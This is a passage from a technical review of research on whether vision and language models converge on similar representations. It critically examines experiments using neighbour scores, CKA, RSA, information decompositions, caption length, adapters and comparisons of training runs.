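Huh and colleagues ran what they call a preliminary test, in which they varied the detail in the captions and kept the images the same. They did not attempt to measure the mutual information of real photographs and captions, which is hard. The images came from Densely Captioned Images, a dataset with unusually long descriptions. Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, condensed each description to various lengths, with instructions to keep as much of the important visual information as possible. The average neighbour score across all their vision and language models rose with caption length.

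We would expect this result given the cap, because longer captions distinguish between images that shorter ones describe alike. But length and detail changed together in the test. A control with short captions padded with uninformative words would show how much of the gain comes from length alone. Koepke and colleagues found that the gain levels off with long captions.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, ran a similar test with newer models and DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, human-written captions. A language model shortened the captions to about 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of their original length. Shorter captions lowered the neighbour scores but hardly changed which pairs of models agreed most.

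Agreement also rose with capability when the captions were a tenth of their original length. Among 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with the vision model DINOv3 and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.66 with the full captions and 0.59 with the short ones. Agreement can therefore rise with capability even when the captions omit most of the detail, so a rising trend is no evidence that the inputs contain the same information.

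Herbst and colleagues also looked for the part of each representation that the modalities share. On the Wikipedia images and captions, they kept only the main directions of variation in each model's space. For most models, the neighbour score stayed the same or rose slightly when 40% of the variance was left. About 100 dimensions accounted for most of the agreement, whereas the language models have 1,536 to 5,120. The researchers suggest that the discarded directions hold mainly noise and information specific to one modality. This may be right, but the directions with the most variation largely determine an item's neighbours, so the score might not fall even if the discarded directions held fine detail that both modalities share.

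### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The mutual information between two inputs does not depend on what anyone wants to use them for. Research on multimodal learning usually starts from a task, such as predicting a label Y from two inputs X₁ and X₂. Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, set out a common way to divide up what the inputs reveal about the label:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

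R is redundant information, which either input provides by itself. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, each of which only one input provides. S is synergistic information, which only the two inputs together provide. In the toy world, if the task is to name the shape, the image and the caption provide 2 bits of redundant information. If the task is to name the colour, the image provides 2 bits of unique information. Information is synergistic if, for example, a photograph shows one tossed coin, a caption reports another, and the task is to say whether they match, because neither input helps without the other.

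Each input alone provides R plus its own unique part, which gives two more equations. There are now three equations for four unknowns, so the division also needs a definition of redundancy. Researchers have proposed several, and estimates for real data depend on which one is used.

### Changing what the modalities share

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested how agreement between separately trained networks depends on redundancy and uniqueness. They also varied heterogeneity, which is how differently two modalities present their content. For example, heterogeneity is low between two languages and high between text and video.

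Tjandrasuwita and colleagues used synthetic inputs with 12 features per modality, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. According to Fang and colleagues, who reused the design, the two modalities share 8 of these features, and each has 4 private ones. The label always depends on 8 features, and the level of uniqueness, U, is the number of these that are private. The label depends only on shared features at U = 0, on six shared features and one private feature from each modality at U = 2, and on all eight private features at U = 8. To add heterogeneity, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues passed the second modality through a fixed network that scrambles its features without losing information. Adding layers to this network increases the heterogeneity.

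They trained a one-layer network to predict the label from the first modality, and networks of 1 to 10 layers to predict it from the second. They repeated this with five seeds and recorded the highest CKA across all pairs of layers. The maximum CKA that any network reached fell as uniqueness increased, at every level of scrambling, and it also fell as the scrambling got deeper. Choosing the best pair of layers favours deep networks, as the previous section explained, but this happens at every level of uniqueness, so it probably doesn't explain why CKA fell as uniqueness increased.

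CKA rose with the number of layers the network had beyond those of the scrambling, but only when uniqueness was low. A deeper network can presumably undo the scrambling and recover the features that the other network also uses. When uniqueness is high, a network that undoes the scrambling recovers private features, which help it predict the label but which the other network never receives. Accuracy rose with depth at every level of uniqueness, but at high uniqueness the typical correlation between depth and CKA fell to about zero. So did the correlation between accuracy and CKA, which was negative in some cases with U above 3.

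Tjandrasuwita and colleagues conclude that the data put an upper limit on alignment, whatever the size of the models. This differs slightly from the limit that Huh and colleagues proposed. If 8 features are always common, the two inputs share 8 bits at every setting, because U changes only the label. Agreement fell because the task rewarded the networks for encoding different features. A narrow task can therefore keep agreement well below what the inputs would allow. Learning many tasks increases the incentive to encode the common features, but also the private ones, which reduce agreement.

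In another experiment, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues used the Wikipedia images and captions from the 2024 test. They randomly deleted a percentage of the characters in the captions and replaced a percentage of the pixels with random values. As the damage increased, the highest neighbour score between the language models and DINOv2 fell. At 5% damage, the models that predicted text better also agreed more with DINOv2. At 25% this relation was reversed, and at 45% there was none.

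Tjandrasuwita and colleagues measure uniqueness by the amount of damage. But the damage mostly destroys shared information and adds noise, and noise is not useful information that only one modality has. Language models may also process garbled text poorly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that losing shared information lowers agreement than that having unique information does.

They also trained transformers on five real datasets, 30 for each modality, with 1 to 10 layers and three seeds per depth. They then correlated how well these models performed with how closely they agreed with the best model of another modality. Four datasets combine video, audio and text, which gives six correlations each. AV-MNIST has only images and audio, which gives two.

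| Dataset | Task | Correlation of agreement with performance |
|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | Sentiment in online videos | −0.37 to −0.15 |
| MOSI | Sentiment in opinion videos | −0.37 to 0.29 |
| UR-FUNNY | Humour in talks | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| MUStARD | Sarcasm in television shows | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| AV-MNIST | Written and spoken digits | 0.94 to 0.97 |

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundancy, which is high for digits and lower for sentiment or sarcasm. The negative correlations are weak evidence that agreement does harm. With 30 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.36 to differ reliably from zero. Only 8 of the 24 correlations in the first four datasets are that strong, and three of these are positive. AV-MNIST is a special case because it pairs each handwritten digit with a recording of someone speaking the same digit, and the two have nothing else in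 common. A network that gets better at recognising digits will therefore almost automatically become more similar to a good network of the other modality.

Estimates of redundancy in real data can also conflict. For AV-MNIST, Fang and colleagues report a redundancy of 0.17 and unique visual information of 0.97, which would make it a dataset with high uniqueness. But a clean image or a clean recording would almost be enough on its own to identify the digit, so nearly all of the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten equally likely digits should be redundant. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues left out the noise that researchers usually add to this dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

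### Training models to agree

The networks in these experiments learned separately, whereas CLIP and similar models learn to give an image and its caption matching representations. This training could produce agreement in a different way, by making each encoder discard information that the other modality lacks.

Fang and colleagues tested this by adding a contrastive term to the training objective to reward the two networks for matching representations of the same item. They varied its weight from 0 to 2, using the synthetic design described above. When 6 or all 8 of the relevant features were shared, accuracy improved with the weight and then levelled off. When 2 or none were shared, accuracy fell steadily. With 4 shared features, it peaked at a weight of about 0.4 to 0.6 and then declined. The similarity scores rose with the weight in every case, so a stronger contrastive term can increase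 agreement between the networks while lowering accuracy.

Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025) prove in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* that a similar loss occurs in a simplified linear setting. Their motivating example is satellite data, where radar might reveal the height of a forest's canopy and optical images its chlorophyll. Each modality has its own targets and its own linear encoder, which compresses the input to K numbers. The optical encoder learns to predict only the optical targets, while the radar encoder learns to predict the radar targets and also, through a further linear step, the optical representation.

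The proof assumes that the optical data predict the optical targets well and the radar targets poorly. If the radar encoder's K numbers could perfectly capture the main directions of the radar targets and also match the optical representation, the optical data would predict the radar targets well, which contradicts the assumption. The encoder therefore cannot do both perfectly, and its representation is less informative about the radar targets than the radar data are.

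Thoreau and colleagues found a similar trade-off with nonlinear networks. In their synthetic images, the modalities shared shape, while texture was specific to one and colour to the other. The networks predicted the targets less accurately as their representations matched more closely, although a small weight on matching made no significant difference. Matching did not reduce accuracy at identifying tree species from real radar and optical series of forests. They assume that the radar data added nothing to the optical data, in which case there was nothing to lose. Both experiments measured performance only on the training data. The theory also treats matching as a regression, unlike standard contrastive training, and does not estimate the size of the loss.

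### The alignment redundancy bound

Shihata (2026), in *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning*, offers a more general result, the alignment redundancy bound. It concerns an objective that rewards two representations, Z₁ and Z₂, for sharing information and penalises each for the information it keeps about its own input:

J = I(Z₁; Z₂) − β · [ I(Z₁; X₁) + I(Z₂; X₂) ]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The main assumption is that the two inputs are independent given the state of the world W. For an image and its caption, this means that they are related only through the scene they both depict. A caption that says the photograph is blurred would violate this assumption, because the blur is a property of the image, not the scene.

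The derivation divides what the representations reveal about W into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Under the assumption, Z₁ and Z₂ share only what they owe to W, and their mutual information is

I(Z₁; Z₂) = I(Z₁; W) + I(Z₂; W) − I(Z₁, Z₂; W) = (R + U₁) + (R + U₂) − (R + U₁ + U₂ + S) = R − S

What a representation keeps about its input is R, its own unique part, and some noise N that has nothing to do with W. Substituting both results into the objective gives

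J = (1 − 2β) · R − S − β · (U₁ + U₂) − β · (N₁ + N₂)

If β is between 0 and ½, redundant information raises J and all other information lowers it. If β is ½ or more, no information raises J, so the best solution is to keep none.

The bound also requires that either the two representations match exactly or neither keeps anything about its input that the other input leaves undetermined. The representations together then can't contain more information about the world than the redundant information in the inputs. In the toy world, an image representation that exactly matched the caption representation could hold the 2 bits about shape but not the 2 bits about colour.

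This condition is much stricter than anything ordinary training achieves. Standard contrastive training doesn't explicitly penalise what a representation keeps, so an image model can retain colour as long as it can still match captions to images. As Shihata notes, the bound concerns the alignment objective and assumes nothing about how representations might converge without it, so it doesn't limit agreement between separately trained models. Their training doesn't push them to drop unique information, but if they keep it, they fall short of full convergence.

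Shihata tested the theory on synthetic data with a shared factor, a private factor for each modality, and a synergistic factor that requires both modalities. The next table shows how well simple probes recovered these factors from the input features and from the representations after training for alignment alone. Higher is better for both accuracy and R², the share of variance that a linear regression predicts.

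| Factor and measure | Input features | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, accuracy | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| Private visual, accuracy | 79.5% | 55.3% |
| Private text, accuracy | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| Synergistic, accuracy | 85.9% | 48.3% |
| Private visual, R² | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Private text, R² | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The shared factor survived almost intact and the synergistic factor fell to chance, as the theory suggests. Classification accuracy for the private factors dropped sharply, but an R² of 0.79 means that most of the private information remained. Shihata's claim that alignment "annihilates" unique information is too strong for this experiment. The CKA between the two representations was 0.91, so they did not match exactly and the strict bound didn't apply. The results also come from only two seeds.

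Shihata's other experiment used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions such as how many blue cubes are behind a cylinder. Training for alignment reduced accuracy from 45.6% to 21.3%. But the questions don't describe the scenes, and their representations never aligned, with a CKA of 0.016 compared with 0.004 for shuffled pairs. Shihata therefore presents the experiment as a demonstration of the effects of forcing such inputs to match, not as a test of the bound. A model with separate shared and private parts reached 39.6%, still below the 42.0% from the original text features alone.

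### The success of CLIP

Huh and colleagues suggest that the missing information may matter little in practice, because CLIP does very well on many purely visual tasks even though its training objective captures only what images and captions share. This is reasonable evidence that losing the other information doesn't make a model useless. But many visual tasks involve naming an object or a scene, and captions tend to include those names, so success on such tasks reveals little about details that captions rarely mention. A model can also be useful without having the same similarity structure as another model, so CLIP's success doesn't show that the cap on alignment is high.

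It is also doubtful that CLIP keeps only shared information. When Herbst and colleagues compared image neighbours with caption neighbours on DOCCI and on COCO, a set with short captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's own image and text representations. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model trained on both modalities, scored higher still. CLIP's two representations are evidently far from an exact match, so its image representation may hold much visual information that captions lack, and some of its success on visual tasks may depend on it.

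## Comparing image and text models in fine detail

In a gallery of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the candidates. An image model and a language model can share neighbours at this level even if their representations match only on what kind of thing a photograph shows. Full convergence would also require a match on finer distinctions, and Koepke and colleagues designed several experiments to test for this.

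### Larger galleries

Suppose the query is a photograph of a red car. A gallery of 1,024 Wikipedia images may contain only a dozen vehicles, so any reasonable image model will place most of them among the ten nearest neighbours, and any reasonable language model will do the same with their captions. A gallery of 15 million images contains many thousands of cars. The image model can now fill all ten places with red cars seen from the same angle, while the language model fills them with captions that name the same make. Both models find closer neighbours than before, but the two sets differ. With k fixed, the neighbour score therefore tests finer detail as the gallery grows.

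Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs from the 2024 test as queries and enlarged the gallery with up to a million more pairs from Wikipedia, or 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. The table shows the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA alongside the chance level, k/(n − 1).

| Gallery | k | Neighbour score | Chance level | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
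| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 |

As the gallery grew to a million, no score between models of the same modality fell by more than about half, while the score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold. At k = 1, the score between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and the score between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. These comparisons favor agreement because models from one family share much of their training. DINOv2 and CLIP's image model have less in common and agreed less.

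Comparing two DINOv2 models helps show whether the low score in the 2024 test reflects noise or real differences in how the models order items. In a large gallery, many candidates are almost equally close. Among 1,024 items, DINOv2's average similarity was 0.80 to the nearest image and 0.72 to the tenth nearest, but among a million items it was 0.91 and 0.89. If each network picked arbitrarily among such near-ties, two image models would agree about as rarely as an image model and a language model do. The two DINOv2 models agree on the nearest neighbour in between a third and a half of cases, so noise can't be the main explanation for the much lower score across modalities. Either the captions lack the details that distinguish close candidates, or the language model arranges those details differently.

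The decline remained when Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers separately for each gallery size, used stronger models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with new ones of about 480 words. They also found it in smaller tests with video and audio.

When k was kept at 1% of the gallery, the score stayed roughly constant as the gallery grew. Whether more capable language models agreed more with DINOv2 also depended on k. Among a million items, this trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the items. In their April 2026 abstract, Koepke and colleagues wrote that alignment degrades as the dataset grows. They explain more precisely in the revised text that coarse agreement survives at every gallery size, but a fixed k stops measuring it. They add that the convergence Gröger and colleagues found in local neighbourhoods is also at this coarse level, since ten neighbours among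 1,024 items are about 1%.

### Overlap above chance

A defender of convergence could reply that even the smallest of these scores is far above chance. Koepke and colleagues report that the remaining overlap is 800 times chance, which is correct for a score of 0.008 among one million items. Among 15 million items, the same score is about 12,000 times chance.

The reply is partly convincing. If the two models agreed only on 14 equally large categories and picked neighbours at random within them, their score would be 14 times chance in any large gallery, but the actual ratio rose from 14 to 12,000. An overlap of 0.008 is what one would expect if both models drew their ten neighbours at random from the same 1,250 of the 15 million items. At face value, the models agree on much more than a few broad categories.

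But a handful of unusual photographs may account for the average. With 1,024 queries, a score of 0.001 at k = 1 means that about one query had the same nearest neighbour in both models. Koepke and colleagues report that most matches in the large galleries are near-duplicates that their filter missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels over. Two models will match such pairs even if they organise everything else differently. The ratio to chance also doesn't measure how much agreement is missing. The two DINOv2 models score at least 0.35 among a million items, which is at least 350,000 times chance.

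### Several captions for one image

The 2024 test pairs each image with exactly one caption, but images and captions don't naturally match one to one. In the Wikipedia collection used for the test, about 7% of captions belong to more than one image, and about a quarter of images have more than one caption. The caption "coat of arms" occurs more than 2,700 times.

Koepke and colleagues replaced one-to-one pairs of images and text with CycleReward, a dataset that has 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real photograph. As they added images per prompt, the neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. Adding captions per photograph lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008. The score declined similarly on real Wikipedia data with up to five images per caption or five captions per image.

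The score almost has to fall in this situation. If 12 images share the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk", each image's ten nearest neighbours in the image model are probably all among the other 11. The language model's gallery contains the prompt only once, and an item can't be its own neighbour, so the prompt's ten nearest neighbours are all other prompts. The overlap is then zero, even if both models arrange lighthouses, harbours and sunsets in the same way.

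For this reason, Koepke and colleagues attribute the result to the protocol rather than the models. To check, they computed other scores from the same representations. As they added images per prompt, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. Both were lower but just as steady when they added captions. A version of the neighbour score that counts everything within a fixed distance, and treats the 12 lighthouses as a single item, was also stable. One therefore can't compare ordinary neighbour scores between datasets with different numbers of captions per image.

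Using several images and several captions of a concept can raise agreement if each set is averaged. He (2025), in *Many to Many Yet Convergent*, averaged the representations in each set and found much stronger agreement than between individual images and captions. He suggests that averaging distils a more universal core of meaning. Agreement could still be mostly coarse, because averaging many photographs of dogs removes whatever distinguishes one dog from another.

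### Longer captions

A caption of a dozen words may not distinguish between two photographs of red cars. If such missing details cause the gap between image and language models, more detailed captions should close it. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash described each photograph at seven lengths, from a sentence of fewer than 15 words to more than 1,000 words. They compared 12 language models with the image model DINOv2, calibrating the scores against shuffled pairings.

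The similarity between models of the same modality gives a ceiling for the similarity between image and text models. Pairs of image models had an RSA of about 0.95 within a family, and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Six language models had an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another on the captions within each class.

Agreement between image and text models rose with caption length, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the vision ceiling in CKA, but only 51–58% in RSA. This gap is consistent with the models agreeing on broad contrasts, which dominate CKA, but disagreeing on many finer comparisons, which count just as much in RSA.

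These percentages depend on the choice of ceiling. With 500-word captions, DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA had an RSA of 0.55, which is 58% of a ceiling of 0.95 but 67% of a ceiling of 0.82. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, so two image models with less in common might give an even lower ceiling.

Herbst and colleagues found a similar gap with the neighbour score. On the Wikipedia images, DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.143 at their best-matching layers, compared with 0.538 for a pair of image models and about 0.5 for a pair of language models. Image and language models score above 0.3 on datasets with careful human captions, so better captions seem to close a good part of the gap, at least in a small gallery.

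The Wikipedia captions were a poor choice for measuring the limit of agreement. When Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe the same 1,024 images, even its shortest captions gave higher agreement than the originals. With longer captions, the RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and stopped rising at around 250 words. The 2024 test probably understated how much the models have in common, but better captions still didn't bring their agreement close to the ceiling.

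### The main directions of variation

To find out where image and language models agree, Koepke and colleagues ranked the directions in each model's space by how much the items vary along them. They then computed RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, varying how many of the top directions they included. RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The top three carry 80% of the weight in CKA, so disagreement in the rest lowered CKA by only 0.01. Across 12 language models, each tested on single images and on class averages, RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of 24 cases.

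The comparison with same-modality pairs is good evidence that the remaining directions contain more than noise. Noise would lower the agreement between two image models too, but their RSA fell by only 0.02 from its peak, and the RSA between two language models fell by 0.003. Koepke and colleagues also note that a model's top directions reproduce its own full ordering better as their number increases. This is weaker evidence, because the full ordering contains the same noise, so the match would improve even if the added directions were pure noise.

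Image and language models may share more than three directions, because a later direction can hold some common structure and still lower RSA if it adds more disagreement than agreement. Herbst and colleagues needed about 100 dimensions to preserve the neighbour score, which collapsed when they kept very few. Three directions may be enough to separate animals from vehicles, but they are too few to determine an item's ten nearest neighbours among a thousand.

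One result from Koepke and colleagues fits poorly with their conclusion that the gap is largest in the finest structure. They computed RSA separately within each class, which tests, for example, whether two models agree on which huskies look alike. Agreement between the modalities within classes reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling, compared with 51–58% for all pairs of images. When they compared only the average of each class's images, the RSA was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 that the least similar pair of image models reached.

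The models come fairly close to the ceiling both on whole classes and on images within a class. The largest shortfall seems to be in comparisons between individual images from different classes, such as whether a particular husky is more like a particular sheep or a particular sofa. Nearly all the pairs in the overall RSA are of this kind. These results are only roughly comparable, though, because Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers separately for the within-class test.

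### Missing information or different organisation

Koepke and colleagues infer from the caption experiment that most of the remaining gap arises because language models arrange details differently from image models, not because the captions lack those details. They describe vision and language models as having separate Umwelten, or perceptual worlds. They reason that if missing information were the cause, longer captions would supply it and agreement would keep rising. Instead agreement stalls, even though image models order fine detail consistently among themselves, and so do language models. Such a difference in arrangement is possible, as the earlier example of objects sorted by shape or by colour shows.

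This inference depends on the quality of the captions. Gemini wrote all of them, and for the longest ones it was instructed to keep adding detail about textures, materials and lighting until the description passed 1,000 words. Beyond about 250 words, it may have repeated itself or added details that make no difference to DINOv2. Some of what an image model represents, such as the exact outline of a face or the grain of a piece of wood, is also hard to describe at any length. Agreement might therefore level off because the longer captions add little useful information.

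High agreement between language models doesn't rule this out, because they are all given the same captions. If a caption omits the shape of a dog's ears, no language model can represent it, yet their representations can still match perfectly. The language models could also lose information that the captions do contain. Koepke and colleagues represented each caption by the average over all its words. A detail in one sentence out of fifty may leave little trace in that average, and every language model would then lose it in the same way.

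Giving each language model an independent description of the same images would set a fairer ceiling for agreement between language models. If their agreement then dropped to about the level found between image and text models, the gap would come largely from what a description happens to include. Koepke and colleagues propose that future work test this more directly by checking whether a system can turn an image into text and back without loss. Their present results make a difference in organisation likely but don't show how much of the gap it explains.

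### Concepts missing from joint training

Another way to test whether image and language models organise the world alike is to connect them and see what the combination can do. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, combine a trained image model and a trained language model using an adapter, a small network that translates image representations into a form the language model can use. If the two models share enough structure, an adapter trained on some concepts should also work for others. There is a precedent in translation, where a linear map (multiplication by a fixed matrix) fitted to some English and Spanish words also translates words outside its training set.

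In *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues reported that adapters fail this test. They describe the experiment more fully in a later paper, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026). They removed all the image-caption pairs they could find that involved zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas or toothbrushes, trained an adapter on the rest, and showed the combined model photographs of the missing things. The image model already recognised all five by itself. The larger system in the table, LLaVA-1.5, has 7 billion parameters, and its test covered ten further concepts.

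| System | Correct without the concepts in training | Correct with the full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches images to text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More powerful adapters hardly helped the small models. LLaVA described one zebra as a black and white striped giraffe, so in that case the visual details reached the language model and only the name was missing.

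LLaVA's better result could mean that the failure shrinks with scale, but the filter may also have missed some examples. Gideoni and colleagues at first removed "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the 20 or so leftover pairs were enough for the model to detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter filter for images roughly halved the model's accuracy on the missing concepts.

Misaligned representations would explain the failure, but so could a lack of suitable training examples. An adapter can only learn to translate directions along which its training images vary. If the representation of zebras depends on a direction along which the other images barely vary, the adapter can't learn to translate it, even between two models with identical similarity structure. Repeating the experiment with two image models would help separate the explanations. If an adapter between them could translate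 concepts missing from its training images, misalignment would better explain the failure between image and language models.

*Misalignment Between Vision-Language Representations in Vision-Language Models*, an earlier paper on the zebra failure, attributes it to text representations clustering by features such as a sentence's first word rather than by meaning. In the two later papers, Gideoni and colleagues instead emphasise that images and text contain different information.

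They also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image models. Versions whose image and language parts had a higher neighbour score, meaning they agreed more, tended to do better on four benchmarks of typical vision-language failures, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two benchmarks that mainly require reasoning, the correlation was close to zero. However, 26 of the 37 image models were fine-tuned versions of the others, some for narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks. Fine-tuning may have made them worse at seeing in general as well as less similar to the language model.

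### Linear maps between images and text

In the ICLR paper, Gideoni and colleagues also claim that no linear map can align image and text representations. The argument, which they set out in the later paper, starts from a condition in linear algebra. Let vᵢ and wᵢ be the representations of concept i in two models. A linear map that sends every vᵢ to wᵢ exists if and only if, for all choices of the weights aᵢ,

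Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

The condition is necessary because linear maps preserve sums. For example, if the vector for "zebra" equals the vector for "horse" plus the vector for "stripes" in the first model, the same must be true in the second.

Gideoni and colleagues tested such relations with analogies like king − man + woman = queen. They gathered about five to ten images for each of 746 concepts, averaged the representations within each concept, and checked 15,455 analogies. Every text model had the right answer among its ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time, while every image model did so less than 45% of the time. Some of the concepts, such as "unreasonable" and "smartest", are very hard to photograph.

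The conclusion that no linear map exists doesn't follow from the experiment. An exact analogy that holds in text but not in images rules out only a linear map from text to images. A linear map from images to text could still exist, because it could discard whatever breaks the analogy in the images. An adapter for LLaVA has to map in this direction.

The condition also concerns exact sums, but real analogies hold only approximately. Image models commonly use 768 numbers per representation, and 746 vectors of that length are almost always linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless all the weights are zero. The image vectors then satisfy the condition automatically, so for any set of text representations, some linear map will send the image vectors to them. That map would have memorised the 746 concepts and would probably fail on new ones. The more defensible claim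 is that no linear map works on new concepts, and the evidence for it comes from the zebra experiment, not the analogies.

Gideoni and colleagues also compared similarities directly, using photographs from COCO. Two street scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 as images but only 0.44 as captions. Two captions about small birds on branches had a similarity of 0.97, but their images had a similarity of −0.06. Overall, the difference between DINOv3's similarities and a text model's was 3.3 times the difference between those of two related text models, but the difference between DINOv3's and those of CLIP's image model was 10.9 times as large as that baseline. The measure probably reflects how widely each model spreads its similarities, so it does not reliably show the effect of modality.

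Both papers claim to refute a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that sufficiently powerful models trained on different modalities should converge to equivalent representations. No experiment is needed to show that such a general claim is false, because a caption such as "green" leaves out the exact shade. Huh and colleagues had already conceded this in 2024, and their weaker version allows agreement to stop at a cap. Experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters cannot show where that cap lies for much larger ones. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial alignment probably holds, and in their analogy test the image models improved slightly with size.

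## Comparing training runs layer by layer

Image models and language models differ in data, design and training objective, so it is hard to tell why their representations disagree. A cleaner test is to train one design several times on the same data with the same objective, changing only the random seed. Any disagreement between the runs then comes from chance. If the runs end up with different similarity structures, the data, design and objective together don't determine the representation.

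Much of the early evidence comes from convolutional networks trained to label photographs. Their early layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Researchers number these layers from the input, so conv1 is the first and conv5 is the fifth.

### Trivial differences

Some differences between runs have no effect on what a network computes. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. The neurons in a layer of 96 can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways. The next layer's weights can also undo any invertible linear map of the representation, such as a rotation or a stretch along some directions.

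Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore rotation but not stretching. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test images, a score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish representations, because almost any pattern of responses to those images is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses. Stretching also affects training, because networks tend to learn the directions of greatest variation first. These directions are similar across random seeds. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the images formed similar patterns along the two main directions of an intermediate layer.

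The measures in this section are insensitive to different things. Canonical correlation, the older family of methods that Kornblith and colleagues tested against CKA, finds the weighted sums of neurons in each network that correlate most strongly.

| Measure | Reordered neurons | Rotation | Stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching of neurons | Ignores | Counts | Counts, except rescaling of single neurons |
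| CKA, and RSA with Euclidean distances | Ignores | Ignores | Counts |
| Linear prediction of one network from another | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores in the predicting network |
| Canonical correlation | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different starting weights. The networks were similar in design to AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, Li and colleagues searched the same layer of another network for the neuron whose responses correlated most strongly with its own. The table shows how many neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5.

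| Layer | Neurons | Without a match |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

Layer size can't explain the poor result in conv4, because larger layers offer more candidates, which makes a chance match more likely. Agreement also doesn't fall steadily with depth, since conv5 did better than conv4. Li and colleagues got similar results when they replaced correlation with mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relationships.

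A neuron with no counterpart in another network may still belong to a group that has one. Li and colleagues give the example of a network with six neurons for faces and another with five. One of the six has no partner, even if both groups cover the same range of faces. To look for such groups, they trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from the neurons in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 neurons were enough to predict a neuron fairly well in conv1, and 2.5 in conv2.

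In conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, with errors between 0.43 and 0.48. The errors were only slightly higher, at about 0.5, when a very strong penalty removed nearly all the weights. But this is weak evidence that the deeper layers have little in common. In conv4, a mild penalty reduced the error from 0.478 to 0.423. An unpenalised map can represent everything that a penalised one can, so training clearly didn't find the best unpenalised maps. Li and colleagues write that they don't fully understand the failure.

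### Matching subspaces

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, developed a more systematic way to match groups of neurons. They treat each neuron as a vector of its responses to the test images. Two groups match if every neuron in either group can be written as a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, with an error of at most a fraction ε of the length of that neuron's vector.

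To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the neurons in one layer from each network. It removes any neuron that the remaining neurons of the other network can't reproduce, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The score is the share of neurons that remain.

For each experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different starting weights, using VGG and ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most convolutional layers had very low similarity scores, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input scored higher, as did layers near the output in some networks, but few of the matches in these layers involved single neurons or small groups.

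Wang and colleagues ask whether the networks learn completely different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. The measure is probably responsible for much of the result, because it scores each neuron only as a pass or a fail. A neuron that is mostly predictable from the other network still fails if the prediction error exceeds the tolerance.

### Predicting one run from another

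Independently trained networks look more alike when similarity is measured by how much of one network's representation can be predicted from another's. In *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2019) trained pairs of networks with different starting weights and used a linear map to predict one network's second-to-last layer from the other's. Depending on the network design, the map explained 63.4% to 87.5% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 53.6% to 65.9% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Networks with more layers generally agreed more.

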